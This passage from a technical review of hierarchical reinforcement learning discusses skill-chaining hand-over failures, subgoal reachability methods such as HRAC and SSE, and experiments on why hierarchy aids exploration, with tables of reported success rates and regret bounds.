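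Toro Icarte and colleagues documented a running robot that reached each turning point at full speed and overshot. Most other evidence comes from skill chaining, where a robot runs separately trained skills one after another.

In *Habitat 2.0* (2021), a simulated home robot that fetches and puts away objects did worse with learned navigation between skills than with perfect navigation. Even with perfect navigation, its success rate fell as the number of interactions grew. Gu, Chaplot and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, explain that a navigation skill may stop where the arm can't reach the object. They let the arm skills move the robot's base too, and rewarded the navigation skill for ending anywhere in a suitable region. Average success on three tasks was 63%, compared with 50% for the best earlier method they tested. In *VER* (2022), a picking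 skill's success rate in its own training task stayed at about 90% when it could also move the base, but results on the full task improved.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, changed the worker's reward instead. Their simulated arm assembles furniture in four stages, using a separate skill for each stage, learned from rewards and demonstrations. An earlier method trains each skill further on the states in which the previous one ends. But a skill that works from more starting states may also end in more varied ones, so the range of states that skills must handle can grow along the chain. Lee and colleagues therefore added a bonus that is higher the more a skill's final state resembles those from which the next skill succeeded. The bonus comes from a second network, trained to distinguish those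 states from the ones where the current skill tends to end.

With the same amount of training, the bonus raised the share of fully assembled tables from 59% to 87%, and of chairs from 0% to 56%. Without it, the agent learned the first three stages of the chair but not the fourth. During training, the positions of the furniture parts after the third stage became more scattered without the bonus and less scattered with it.

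The earlier method can still work on a short chain. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) trained skills for reaching, grasping and lifting a cube. They saved the complete simulator state at the end of each successful run and started the next skill from these states. The full chain succeeded 86% of the time, and the skills succeeded in 95.6%, 91.2% and 98.5% of the attempts that got to them. Each rate was within 3 percentage points of the skill's success rate alone, so most failures came from the skills themselves rather than the hand-over.

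The effect of the arm's posture is harder to judge from these papers. Gu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues return the arm to a rest position after every skill, so their hand-over failures come from the robot's location or from objects. Nouri and colleagues let the arm continue from where the previous skill left it, but they trained each skill on those same positions.

### Side effects and hovering

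A subgoal such as "bowl on the plate" leaves the rest of the room unspecified. In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can reduce success, using ten chains of three simulated kitchen skills that usually failed. The skills succeeded 79% of the time on average when run alone, which would give about 49% for a chain of three if they didn't affect each other. Instead, 88.5% of runs completed the first skill, 34.3% the first two and 7.6% all three.

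To find the cause, Wagh and colleagues put parts of the scene back to their usual state whenever the robot got stuck:

| What they restored | Chains completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| The arm | 13.2% |
| The arm and the drawers | 21.2% |
| The arm and objects that earlier skills had moved | 26.8% |
| Everything | 51.8% |

Open drawers and displaced objects accounted for most of the recoverable failures. The arm had little effect, but the simulator already reset it between skills, so this result doesn't show whether its posture matters.

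These skills were trained to imitate demonstrations, so none of them was exploiting a reward. The gap is the same, though, because "open the drawer" was trained without regard to a later skill that was trained only with the drawer closed. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, found a similar gap with another set of skills trained by imitation. Picking up an object worked in 28 of 29 tests from a clean start, but chained runs of ten household tasks completed only 19.5% of the planned steps on average, as judged by one person from video.

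Penalising every side effect would not solve the problem, because the next skill may depend on one. Wagh and colleagues trained a skill to restore drawers. Together with extra training of the later skills, it raised the success rate of the full chains from 7.6% to 26.5%, compared with 12.9% for returning the arm and trying again. But in one chain where a later skill had to operate the drawer, restoring it lowered success from 32% to 21%.

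There is less evidence of outright damage by workers that learn from rewards. Gu and colleagues warn that a robot may knock an object it needs later out of reach, and Lee and colleagues warn that it may throw parts away, but neither group measured how often this happens.

The claim that a worker may hover just outside its success radius is also supported mainly by argument. Suppose a worker earns 0.9 per step for being close, and arriving earns 5 but ends the attempt. With ten steps left, hovering earns 9. A reward equal to minus the distance is safer here, because every step outside the radius lowers the total. Nouri and colleagues report a similar case. An earlier version of their lifting reward depended on the cube's height, and the agent held the cube partway up, collecting reward at every step instead of finishing the lift. They fixed this by rewarding only new maximum heights. They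 don't specify whether the flat agent or the lifting skill behaved this way, and they give no figures.

### Giving the worker some of the task reward

The most general fix is to add the task reward, multiplied by a weight, to the worker's subgoal reward. FeUdal Networks used this method and performed worse without it. Manenti and Iannelli varied the weight in their grid experiments and found that giving the worker some task reward sped up convergence. Neither set of experiments measured whether workers returned control in states that were better for the rest of the task.

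In sparse-reward tasks, the repair may not prevent the failures described above. Suppose the office robot can fall to the bottom of the stairs in 5 steps or walk down in 60, and the subgoal reward is 1 on arrival. At a discount of 0.99, falling gives the worker a higher return. If the task immediately deducts 5 for the damage, a weight of 0.09 on the task reward is enough to make walking better. Now suppose there is no penalty, but the damaged robot never gets to the loading bay, where an intact one would earn 1 after another 200 steps. The weight then has to be above 5.5, and no weight is large enough if the worker's return stops at its own subgoal.

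A large weight also undermines the division between the levels. The worker may ignore the manager's subgoal and pursue the task reward directly, as a flat agent would. Its estimates also depend on where the task reward is and what the manager will do next, so it has more to relearn when the task changes. Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding avoids this dependence.

Some methods add information about the rest of the task only at the hand-over. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) estimates how much task reward is likely to follow from each possible final state, and directs each skill towards those with high values. This amounts to using those values as g, the subgoal value of the final state, in Sutton and colleagues' formula for training an option. The worker can then learn to line up with the stairs, or to avoid damage that would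 matter later. But these values hold only for one task, and Lee and colleagues' bonus similarly depends on which skill comes next. *BOSS* (2025) criticises existing repairs of this kind for assuming that designers can keep retraining their skills.

Keeping skills independent of the task can let a designer reuse them. Nouri and colleagues froze the skills for reaching, grasping and lifting, which had never been rewarded for stacking, and trained one new skill to place the cube on top of another. The combined chain succeeded in 71.6% of attempts.

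## Managers that ask for the impossible or the trivial, 2017 to 2026

In most two-level designs, the manager learns only from the task reward. That reward depends on where the robot goes, not on whether it reaches its subgoals, so it doesn't directly train the manager to set subgoals that the worker can reach.

### When a subgoal is only a direction

Suppose the office robot's manager picks a new subgoal every ten steps, and it picks a point 40 steps down a straight corridor. Ten steps later the robot has covered a quarter of the distance, and the manager picks again. A point ten steps ahead would have led to the same moves, task reward and final position. The two subgoals therefore have the same value, and the manager never learns to prefer the one within reach. If the worker slows down as it approaches a target, the manager may even learn to prefer the distant one.

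A subgoal that the worker can't reach gives it only a direction. That can work, and the managers in FeUdal Networks set directions by design. But a worker rewarded only on arrival will never receive that reward, and the direction stops being useful where a corridor bends. HIRO's managers can only choose subgoals within a certain straight-line distance, but Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, still found some of these subgoals inside the walls of the ant maze.

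Allowing distant subgoals also gives the manager more options to search. On an open grid of 100 by 100 squares, a worker that moves one square at a time can reach at most 221 squares within ten steps. A manager that can pick any of the 10,000 squares has about 45 times as many subgoals to evaluate as one limited to those 221.

A subgoal can also require no movement. If the manager picks the robot's current position, a worker rewarded for being close to the subgoal does best by standing still. This wastes time, but until the agent finds its first task reward, every subgoal has earned the manager zero, so it can't learn from reward to avoid this one.

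The manager can also pass on the final goal, leaving the worker to face the whole task as a flat agent would. This is the right choice when the goal is ten steps away, but if it is 400 steps away, a worker rewarded for getting closer to the goal may head straight for it and get stuck at the first wall.

### Fining the manager for missed subgoals

Because HAC's relabeled records cover only places the robot reached, Levy and colleagues also test some subgoals. During a test, the worker pursues the subgoal without random exploratory actions, so a miss reflects its lack of skill and not its exploration. If it misses after H attempts, the manager receives a reward of −H. An ordinary decision brings a reward of −1, so with H = 10 a missed subgoal is penalized as much as ten ordinary decisions.

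A penalty lowers the value of one subgoal but doesn't show the manager which nearby subgoal would have been better. *MENTOR* (2024) argues that penalising the manager does not fully ensure that the worker succeeds. Penalties stored in the manager's memory can also go out of date as the worker improves.

### Keeping subgoals within k steps

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, limit the manager's choices instead. Let d(s, g) be the average number of steps that the best possible policy needs to get from state s to subgoal g. If the manager chooses every k steps, its subgoals must satisfy

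d(s, g) ≤ k

They proved that this limit does not reduce the reward a manager can collect in a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result. Suppose a subgoal g is 40 steps away and the worker always follows a shortest route. After ten steps the worker is at some place x. Those ten steps are also a shortest route to x, because any quicker way to x would give a quicker way to g. If the manager had picked x, the worker could have made the same ten moves, collected the same task reward and ended in the same state. Replacing every distant subgoal in this way produces a manager that stays within the limit and collects the same reward.

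The proof assumes a perfect worker, which no agent has while it is learning. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is not true in Ant Push, where the robot can jam the block permanently.

In a random world, even a perfect worker may miss x. The 2021 paper therefore replaces g with a lottery. The manager picks each place x with the probability that the worker would have ended up there if sent to g. The loss from this replacement is at most

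μ k R_max / [2(1 − γ)²]

R_max is the largest task reward in one step, and γ is the discount per manager decision. μ measures how much randomness changes where the robot ends up, and is zero in a deterministic world.

Zhang and colleagues define μ as the largest change in the probability of any single end state, which understates the change when the worker can end up in many places. If 1,000 equally likely end states are replaced by 1,000 different ones, each probability changes by only 0.001, although the two sets of outcomes don't overlap. The bound does hold if μ is instead the sum of the changes over all end states. With γ = 0.99, this sum must be below 0.02 for the bound to be informative, because no return can exceed k R_max/(1 − γ).

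In practice, their method, HRAC, uses a penalty instead of a strict limit. It adds this term to the loss that the manager's network minimises:

η max(d(s, g)/k − 1, 0)

With k = 10, a subgoal 40 steps away has a penalty of 3η, and a subgoal within ten steps has none. Because the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient gives the direction to move the subgoal to bring it within reach. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this loss term with a HAC-style penalty in the manager's reward, the agents did worse.

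HRAC has to learn the distances. It divides the map into cells and keeps a table with a row and a column for every cell visited so far. Whenever the robot gets from one cell to another within k steps, the agent changes that pair's entry from 0 to 1. The trips come from many versions of the worker, so a 1 means that at least one version made the trip within k steps.

The agent then trains a network ψ that places cells close together if they are within k steps of each other and far apart if they are not. For each pair of cells, the loss is

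- max(‖ψ(g₁) − ψ(g₂)‖ − ε, 0) if the entry is 1
- max(ε + δ − ‖ψ(g₁) − ψ(g₂)‖, 0) if the entry is 0

where ε is the radius that stands for k steps and δ is a safety gap. The network also gives estimates for cells that are not yet in the table. A single network gives the same distance in both directions, so environments with one-way moves need two.

HRAC learned faster than HIRO on all four ant tasks in the 2021 paper and reached higher final performance, averaged over five runs. It did about as well as a version that received a perfect table, so errors in the learned distances probably had little effect on performance. But a table of cells is practical only when the subgoal space is small, such as positions on a floor plan. The method also doesn't penalize choosing the robot's current position as a subgoal, so it does nothing to prevent trivial subgoals.

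### Landmark graphs and strict execution

Another way to avoid subgoals inside walls is to choose from places the robot has already been. DHRL, from 2022, builds a set of landmarks by repeatedly adding the visited state farthest from those already chosen. It links the landmarks in a graph, finds the shortest route to the goal and gives the worker one landmark at a time. Kaelbling's HDG did much the same with landmarks supplied by a designer.

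The length of each link comes from the worker's own value estimates. If the worker receives −1 per step until it arrives, a value of Q corresponds to

n = log(1 + (1 − γ)Q) / log γ

steps. With γ = 0.99, a value of −9.56 means ten steps. These estimates fluctuate during training, so the lengths do too. The agent also can't choose a landmark in a place it has never visited, which slows exploration.

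*Strict Subgoal Execution* (2026) argues that hindsight relabeling often fails to correct a manager that picks infeasible subgoals. Suppose the manager sends the robot to a point behind a wall, and the robot ends up in front of it. The relabeled record shows only a successful trip to the front of the wall, so the manager's network estimates the value of the point behind the wall from nearby places. That estimate may be high if the point is close to the final goal.

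The paper's method, SSE, records a failed subgoal as a failure. The manager picks a subgoal anywhere on the map, and a graph supplies waypoints along the way. The manager keeps that subgoal until the robot reaches it or fails. A failure ends the episode with a reward of zero, so the manager earns nothing for choosing an unreachable subgoal. The agent also stores the last waypoint it reached as a successful subgoal. If trips to an area often fail, SSE lengthens the graph's routes through it, and the planner looks for a detour.

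In one task, the ant must collect two keys in order before going to the goal. After about 3 million steps, SSE learned to do this with three manager decisions. It failed to learn the task when the researchers replaced its special memory with an ordinary one, or its manager with a conventional one that used hindsight relabeling. In an easier task with one key, SSE reached a 60% success rate after 1,658 episodes, while two other graph-based methods, BEAG and NGTE, never reached that rate. In a maze with a narrow passage but no keys, SSE needed 432 episodes and BEAG 425, so strict execution mattered mainly when the manager had to put several subgoals in order.

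The comparison favours SSE somewhat, because the researchers tuned its settings for each task and ran the other methods with their published settings. SSE also has to end the episode after every failure, which is easy in a simulator but takes time with a real robot.

### Using the worker's results

The agent can also judge a subgoal by what happened when the worker tried to reach it. Luo and colleagues penalise both the manager and the worker according to R, the final distance to the subgoal divided by the starting distance. If the worker starts 10 metres away and ends 3 metres away, R is 0.3. If it starts 5 metres away and ends 2 metres away, R is 0.4, so the first subgoal counts as more reachable even though the worker ended farther from it. R is 0.75 after ten steps towards a subgoal 40 steps down a straight corridor, and 1 if the subgoal is behind a wall and the worker waits at the wall.

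Removing the manager's penalty lowered performance more than removing the worker's. The manager ignored what the worker could do when the weight on its penalty was too small, and stopped exploring when the weight was too large. Luo and colleagues set R to zero, the best possible score, when the subgoal is the robot's current position, so only the task reward discourages the manager from choosing it.

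Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, focus on how predictable the result is. A robot might be able to squeeze through a narrow doorway but often get stuck, whereas it reliably reaches a nearby junction. Their agent trains a network to predict where the worker will be after c steps, given the current state and the subgoal. The network can represent several separate outcomes, such as a block that slides clear and one that jams. The potential is

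Φ = −β × (total variance of the predicted outcome)

and the manager receives the change in potential on top of the task reward. As their algorithm applies it, a subgoal with variance v costs the manager βv at once, and the manager gets βv back at its next decision. With a discount of 0.99, the lasting cost is only about 1% of βv. The method can therefore guide early learning without changing much about which behaviour is best.

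They trained each agent for 5 million steps, five times per task. The table gives average success rates with standard errors:

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% ± 5.4 | 5.9% ± 5.9 | 0% |
| Ant Push | 18.6% ± 10.7 | 13.4% ± 10.1 | 18.0% ± 18.0 |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% ± 2.4 | 79.0% ± 6.7 | 83.2% ± 3.9 |

Only the result on Ant Fall is clear. When an average equals its standard error, only one of the five runs succeeded at all, so HRAC's 18% on Ant Push comes from a single run with a success rate of about 90%. Srivastava and Jerath expected little gain in the maze, where the robot moves predictably and can usually undo a mistake.

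### How far ahead to aim

If every subgoal has to be within ten steps, a 400-step trip takes at least 40 decisions. With a limit of 100 steps it could take four, but the worker will miss more of its subgoals.

Short subgoals have a less obvious drawback, which Ke, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. The manager has to compare subgoals by their estimated distance to the final goal, and these estimates get noisier with distance. Suppose the goal is T steps ahead, and the manager compares a subgoal k steps forward with one k steps back. If the typical error is a fraction σ of the true distance, the manager picks the wrong one with probability

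N( −2k / (σ √[(T − k)² + (T + k)²]) )

where N is the cumulative normal distribution. With T = 400 and errors of 10%, a manager that looks ten steps ahead goes the wrong way 36% of the time. One that looks 100 steps ahead does so about 3 times in 10,000.

Ke and colleagues therefore start from the final goal and work backwards. If the goal seems too far for the worker, the agent replaces it with a place roughly halfway, and repeats this until the target seems to be within reach. Passing on the final goal is then a deliberate choice that the agent makes only when the goal is close. They compared this rule with versions that always made a fixed number of replacements. These are the success rates:

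| Replacements | Point maze | Humanoid maze | Ant soccer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 12% | 13% |
| Always one | 69% | 9% | 16% |
| Always two | 37% | 2% | 0% |
| Always three | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Until within reach | 82% | 42% | 16% |

Always making two or three replacements was worse than making none. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors build up with each replacement, or that the final target no longer suits the worker.

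Errors in value estimates can also lead a manager to choose a poor subgoal over a better one. Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *RD-HRL* for offline learning, where the agent can't try out its subgoals. Suppose one recorded trip goes from the office to the stairs and another from the stairs to the loading bay. The agent has to infer that the two connect, and if it does this badly, it will undervalue the stairs. Their method first chooses a target from regions where recorded trips meet, and the manager then picks a subgoal on the way there.

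Papernotes' summary of the *RD-HRL* paper reports that the method scored 81.1 and 72.9 on two very large ant mazes, compared with 52.9 and 39.2 for HIQL, which it builds on. The scores fell to 27.8 and 32.6 when the worker received the chosen regions directly, without a manager to break up the trip, so a target that is reliable for planning can still be too far away for the worker.

The best interval between decisions also varies. Srivastava and Jerath tried intervals from 5 to 100 steps in the ant maze. Ten steps worked best, 20 was about as good, and learning became unstable at 50 and above. Luo and colleagues' agent succeeded about 90% of the time in an ant maze with any interval from 5 to 50 steps, so an agent that accounts for the worker's results may be less sensitive to this choice.

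### Whether a weak worker holds the manager back

Most of these methods estimate reachability at least partly from what the worker has done so far. Suppose a worker covers 3 metres in ten steps before training and could cover 10 metres after it. If the manager only sets subgoals within 3 metres, the worker gets its full reward for stopping there. It may then never practise going farther, and the estimate of what it can reach would stay too low.

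HRAC partly avoids this because entries in its table only change from 0 to 1. One fast trip by any version of the worker permanently extends the limit, and earlier slow trips don't count against it. But a trip has to exceed the current limit first, by chance or because the manager accepted the penalty. SSE counts early failures, but starts to use them only after a number of successful visits. It also lets a separate exploration rule choose the subgoals in 10% to 20% of episodes, even late in training.

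A manager that favors predictable results might settle on subgoals that keep the robot almost still. Srivastava and Jerath checked for this in Ant Push by plotting where the worker ended up after 1, 3 and 5 million steps. The end points moved closer to the subgoals instead of gathering around the starting position. This is encouraging, but the plots cover only a few moments in one task.

Other methods deliberately widen the manager's choices. *MENTOR* limits how far away subgoals can be, keeping them easy at first and allowing harder ones as the worker learns. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals* (2025) combines a model that favours reliable subgoals with another that generates more varied ones. To test directly whether a weak worker holds the manager back, researchers could replace the worker with a fully trained one partway through learning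 and measure whether the manager's subgoals then move farther away.

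## Tests of why hierarchy helps agents that explore, 2008 to 2026

If the state contains everything relevant to the task, a hierarchical agent can never do better than the best flat agent, because the best action depends only on the current state. A flat policy could send the office robot's motors the same commands as a hierarchy would, all the way to the loading bay, without ever choosing a subgoal. A hierarchy can therefore help only by reducing the experience or computation an agent needs to find a good policy.

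### Options compared with experience replay

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that benefits credited to options in earlier experiments came from experience replay, which stores an agent's past steps and uses them for further updates. Many methods that discover options use replay to learn each option's policy, but the flat agents in the comparisons often had no replay.

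One test used Four Rooms, with a start in the top left room, a goal near the bottom right corner and a reward of 1 at the goal. Three agents used ordinary Q-learning for 20 episodes. The first then received the four doorways as subgoals and used replay to learn an option for each. The second had no options but replayed its whole experience four times, which took as many updates as learning the four options. The third continued with ordinary Q-learning. Over 50 runs, the first two agents improved equally, and both did much better than the third.

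Replay is now standard in flat agents too, so it no longer explains much of the difference in newer comparisons. But the experiment casts doubt on older evidence for options.

### When doorway options keep the agent from the goal

Jong and colleagues also gave agents perfect doorway options and varied when and where the agents could use them. An agent that could use all four options everywhere from the start did worse than the flat agent. Before it finds the first reward, this agent chooses at random, and every option takes it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. Machado and colleagues later found the same problem when they measured diffusion time.

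Jong and colleagues got good results with the same options in two ways. One agent received the options only after 20 episodes, when it already knew roughly where the goal was. Another could use them from the start, except in the room with the goal, so its designer had to know which room that was.

A common way to avoid aimless wandering is to start all value estimates too high, so that the agent keeps trying unfamiliar actions until their estimates fall. With this method, a flat agent learned as fast as one with perfect options, even though one of those options led straight to the goal. Before an agent can settle on an option, it has to learn in every state that no other action is better, which takes as much experience as learning without options.

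Options helped reliably when they replaced basic actions instead of adding to them. One agent could use only options in the first three rooms and only basic actions in the last. It had to learn about only the doorways and the last room, instead of all 104 cells, and it learned very quickly. An agent that had to discover this arrangement would first need to explore the three rooms, which is the effort the arrangement saves. Jong and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead learn from several empty rooms to pass straight through new ones, in which case the benefit would come from reusing past experience.

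### Four explanations tested on the ant

Nachum and colleagues ran a more detailed test in 2019, with neural networks and four ant tasks. Two were HIRO's maze and its course with a movable block. In the other two, the robot had to push a small block to a target, in a maze in one task and without a maze in the other. Each agent trained five times per task, for 10 million steps each time. HIRO did best among the hierarchical methods, while flat agents made almost no progress, even with n-step returns.

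The paper sorts the usual explanations for such a gap into four hypotheses:

| | Learning from experience | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Longer decisions | Reward has fewer decisions to travel back over | Random choices last for several steps and carry the robot farther |
| More meaningful decisions | It is easier to learn the value of a change in position than of a joint torque | Trying random positions reveals more than trying random torques |

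HIRO's manager normally picks a subgoal every ten steps and learns from records that cover ten steps. Nachum and colleagues varied each of these intervals while keeping the other at ten.

The training interval mattered most in the maze and the movable-block course, where the manager had to learn from records longer than one step. Lengthening the records further brought no consistent benefit. A longer exploration interval tended to help on every task except the maze. But even when the manager picked a new subgoal at every step, the agent often made clear progress, while the flat agents did not. The length of the manager's decisions therefore explained only part of the gap between the hierarchical and flat agents.

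One experiment tested whether meaningful decisions make learning easier by training a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. The shadow agent chose joint torques directly. Its training data was 70% its own experience and 30% the hierarchical agent's, so it didn't have to explore well by itself. If values are much easier to learn for positions than for torques, the shadow agent should have fallen behind.

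With 3-step returns, the best length Nachum and colleagues tried, the shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchy on three tasks and slightly worse in the maze. They concluded that meaningful decisions made almost no difference to learning from experience. Longer decisions did help, but n-step returns gave a flat agent nearly the same benefit. The shadow agent also needed the experience the hierarchy had collected, because n-step returns alone had not been enough.

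### Two flat explorers

The next step was to get good experience without a hierarchy. Nachum and colleagues built two agents for this, both with 3-step returns.

Explore & Exploit trains one policy on the task reward and another, the explorer, to reach target positions on the map. The targets come from a random process that changes gradually. Every few steps, the agent picks a policy to control the robot, the explorer with probability 0.2 and the task policy with probability 0.8. Both policies learn from all the experience.

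Switching Ensemble trains five policies on the task reward. Every few steps it picks one of them at random to control the robot. The policies differ because they learn separately, so the robot tries several consistent ways of moving.

Explore & Exploit matched the hierarchy on every task except pushing the small block through the maze, and Switching Ensemble matched the hierarchy on every task except the movable-block course. Keeping the same policy in control for several steps almost always worked better than switching at every step.

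These agents are flat only in that no learned manager directs them. The explorer in Explore & Exploit is much like HIRO's worker and receives the same kind of goals, x and y coordinates. Its success shows that an agent can do without a learned manager on three of the tasks, though it may still need goals. Both agents also did worse when their policies shared one network, as HIRO did when its manager and worker shared one.

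Switching Ensemble uses no goals, but its policies need task reward to learn anything useful. HIRO's courses provide that reward at every step. If the only reward were at the end, the five policies would have nothing to learn from until one of them reached it by chance.

Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only hierarchies with fixed intervals and supplied the coordinates instead of making the agents learn a subgoal space. They also note that they did not test transfer to new tasks, and that tasks with sparser rewards may need other kinds of exploration. Within these limits, their result agrees with Liu and Jing's finding that extra options in option-critic mainly made up for poor exploration.

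### When the mathematics favours a hierarchy

*Online Learning and Planning in Cognitive Hierarchies* (2023) calculates how much hierarchy can reduce the effort of learning a grid world, where worst-case effort grows with the square of the number of states. Five rooms of 90 cells make 450 states, so learning the whole map takes effort proportional to 450² = 202,500. Learning each room separately, and then how to move between rooms, takes 5 × 90² + 5² = 40,525. If the rooms are alike and the agent has to learn only one, this falls to 90² + 5² = 8,125. Dividing the map therefore reduces the effort by a factor of about five, and reusing what the agent learned in one room reduces it by about another five.

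The savings depend on how many choices the manager has. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that the experience a manager needs is proportional to

|S| |G| |Ω| / [(1 − γⁿ)³ ε²]

where |S|, |G| and |Ω| are the numbers of states, goals and options, n is the length of an option and ε is the error allowed. With γ = 0.99, options of ten steps reduce this about 870-fold compared with single steps, if the number of choices stays the same. But if an agent with four basic actions needs a separate option for every possible ten-step sequence, it has 4¹⁰, or about a million, options. The manager then needs about 300 times more experience than a flat agent. The experience for training the worker comes on top of this.

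Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, analysed tasks made up of repeated parts. They measured regret, which is the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with the best policy. Suppose a task has |S| states, which fall into regions of K different kinds. Let M be the largest number of states in a region, including its exits. Over T episodes with an average length of at most H steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds on regret are

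- flat agent: H^(3/2) |S| √(|A| T)
- agent that knows the regions: H^(3/2) M √(K |A| T)

where |A| is the number of basic actions. The second bound is lower when M√K is less than |S|.

For example, a building might have 100 rooms, each with 50 positions and four exits, so |S| is 5,000 and M is 54. If all the rooms are alike, K is 1 and the second bound is about 93 times lower. If they are all different, K is 100 and the bound is still about 9 times lower, because the agent knows that a single step can lead only to another position in the same room or to one of its exits.

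The agent must know in advance where the regions are and which ones are alike, but it doesn't need a manager to use this knowledge. In Wen and colleagues' method, the agent draws a plausible model of the environment before each episode, based on what it has seen so far, and computes a policy for that model. If it computes the best policy exactly, it acts as well as any flat agent could with that model. The bound is therefore lower because the agent knows the structure of the task, whether or not it acts through subgoals.

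Two newer papers analyse agents that do learn separate policies for the manager and the worker. Drappo, Robert and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, assume a sparse reward and a known division into subtasks. They identify features of the division that give their method a lower regret bound than the best flat approach. In their experiments, the method consistently did better than flat agents. Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, bound the number of episodes that an agent needs when both levels learn at once. Manenti and Iannelli had proved that two levels can learn together, but did not show how quickly.

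Suppose there are R rooms with s states each, and an episode consists of m subtasks of h steps. Let k be the number of different subtasks, ε the error allowed and δ the allowed probability of failure. Jonsson and colleagues converted Drappo and colleagues' regret bound into episodes for comparison. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for sparse rewards are:

| Method | Episodes needed |
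|---|---|
| Flat version of Jonsson and colleagues' method | R s \|A\| m² h² / ε² |
| Jonsson and colleagues | s \|A\| m² h² / ε² |
| Drappo and colleagues | k s \|A\| m h / (ε² δ²) |

Jonsson and colleagues' bound is lower than the flat agent's by a factor of R, the number of rooms. Part of this difference again comes from prior knowledge, because their agent knows from the start that moves have the same effects in every room, while the flat agent has to learn the effects separately for each room. Sparse rewards also make the result stronger. When reward can arrive at any step, the hierarchical bound is lower only if R is greater than h², where h is the number of steps in a subtask. With ten-step subtasks, that requires more than 100 rooms.

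The proof also requires a worker that is nearly perfect at its subtask to finish where a perfect worker would and to collect nearly the same task reward. Suppose a worker earns 1 for leaving a room by the left door and 0.99 for leaving by the right. If it goes right, it is almost perfect by its own measure, but the robot ends up in the wrong place for the manager's plan. In every example that Jonsson and colleagues know meets their conditions, the best worker always finishes in the same place. Drappo and colleagues assume this outright, along with no reward before the end of a subtask.

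Jonsson and colleagues tested their method on grids of small rooms, from 4 rooms up to 324, with three runs per setting. They counted the episodes each agent needed before it could guarantee that its policy was good enough. This number grew with the square root of the number of rooms for the hierarchical agent. The flat agent became too slow to test beyond 100 rooms. With only a few rooms, the hierarchical agent took longer than the flat agent to reach its guarantee, although it found a good policy in fewer episodes.

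These formulas all give upper limits, so a smaller value doesn't prove that an agent will learn faster. Except for Wen and colleagues' formula, they also measure how close an agent gets to the best policy its hierarchy allows, which may be worse than the best flat policy.

Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) conclude in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* that, in deterministic tasks with sparse rewards, skills help less when the solutions are hard to compress, meaning that they contain few repeated patterns. A combination lock with a random code is an extreme case, because no sequence of choices is more useful than any other until the agent knows the code.

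### Newer comparisons with flat agents

Cho and Tran compared their flat method with a hierarchy in nine sparse-reward environments, three grids and six continuous, with ten runs each. Both methods used the same Laplacian-based rewards. The hierarchy used them to train subpolicies in advance, and the comparison counted the experience from that training. The flat method needed less experience than the hierarchy in all nine environments.

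The hierarchy outperformed the four other flat agents in five of the nine tasks: two grid mazes, two mazes with a point-like robot and the hardest of three ant mazes. These flat agents had no Laplacian-based rewards, so the wins could come from the rewards instead of the hierarchy. Two of these agents did well in the easier ant mazes but got worse as the mazes became more complex.

On a task of moving a robot's gripper to a target, the hierarchy learned nothing, while Cho and Tran's method did well with the same rewards. Cho and Tran attribute the failure to the hierarchy's long actions. In two mazes, they also gave both methods the same random rewards in place of the Laplacian-based ones. Their method still did much better than the hierarchy, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on good exploration rewards.

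The experiment covers only one kind of hierarchy. Each environment has a single task, so the hierarchical agent does all the training its subpolicies need but never reuses them on another task.

Many comparisons still lack a strong flat agent. Elashaal and colleagues report that their hierarchical agent found targets more often than a flat one in a simulated drone search. The flat agent, their only baseline, used the same basic learning algorithm but had no equivalent of the worker's distance reward and no method for exploring over several steps. Given Nachum and colleagues' findings, these differences could explain much of the gap.

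### Reusing skills on many tasks

Klissarov and colleagues defend hierarchy by comparing options to software libraries. A programmer with unlimited time and only one program to write might choose assembly language, which gives the most control over the machine. Most programmers use libraries instead, because they write many programs and change them later. An agent that faces many tasks or a changing environment could reuse its options in the same way. Tests on a single task include the training needed to learn the options but omit the training saved by reusing them later.

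Some theoretical results support this. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an agent that has learned from earlier tasks how to reach each region's exits and how to act within the region. On a new task that fits these regions, the agent's regret bound is lower than that of UCB-VI, a standard flat algorithm. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) considers a ring of N places, with one task for reaching each place. A flat agent has to store on the order of N² values, while a hierarchical agent needs on the order of N log N. For 1,024 places, that is roughly a million values compared with 10,000.

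There is less experimental evidence. Earlier training helped the hierarchical agents of Dayan and Hinton, Bacon and colleagues, and Manenti and Iannelli after the goal moved, but all three experiments used small grids. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning for efficient exploration and transfer* (Steccanella, Totaro and colleagues, 2020) describes subtasks designed for reuse. The agent compresses the part of the state shared by a range of sparse-reward tasks into regions, and learns to move between them.

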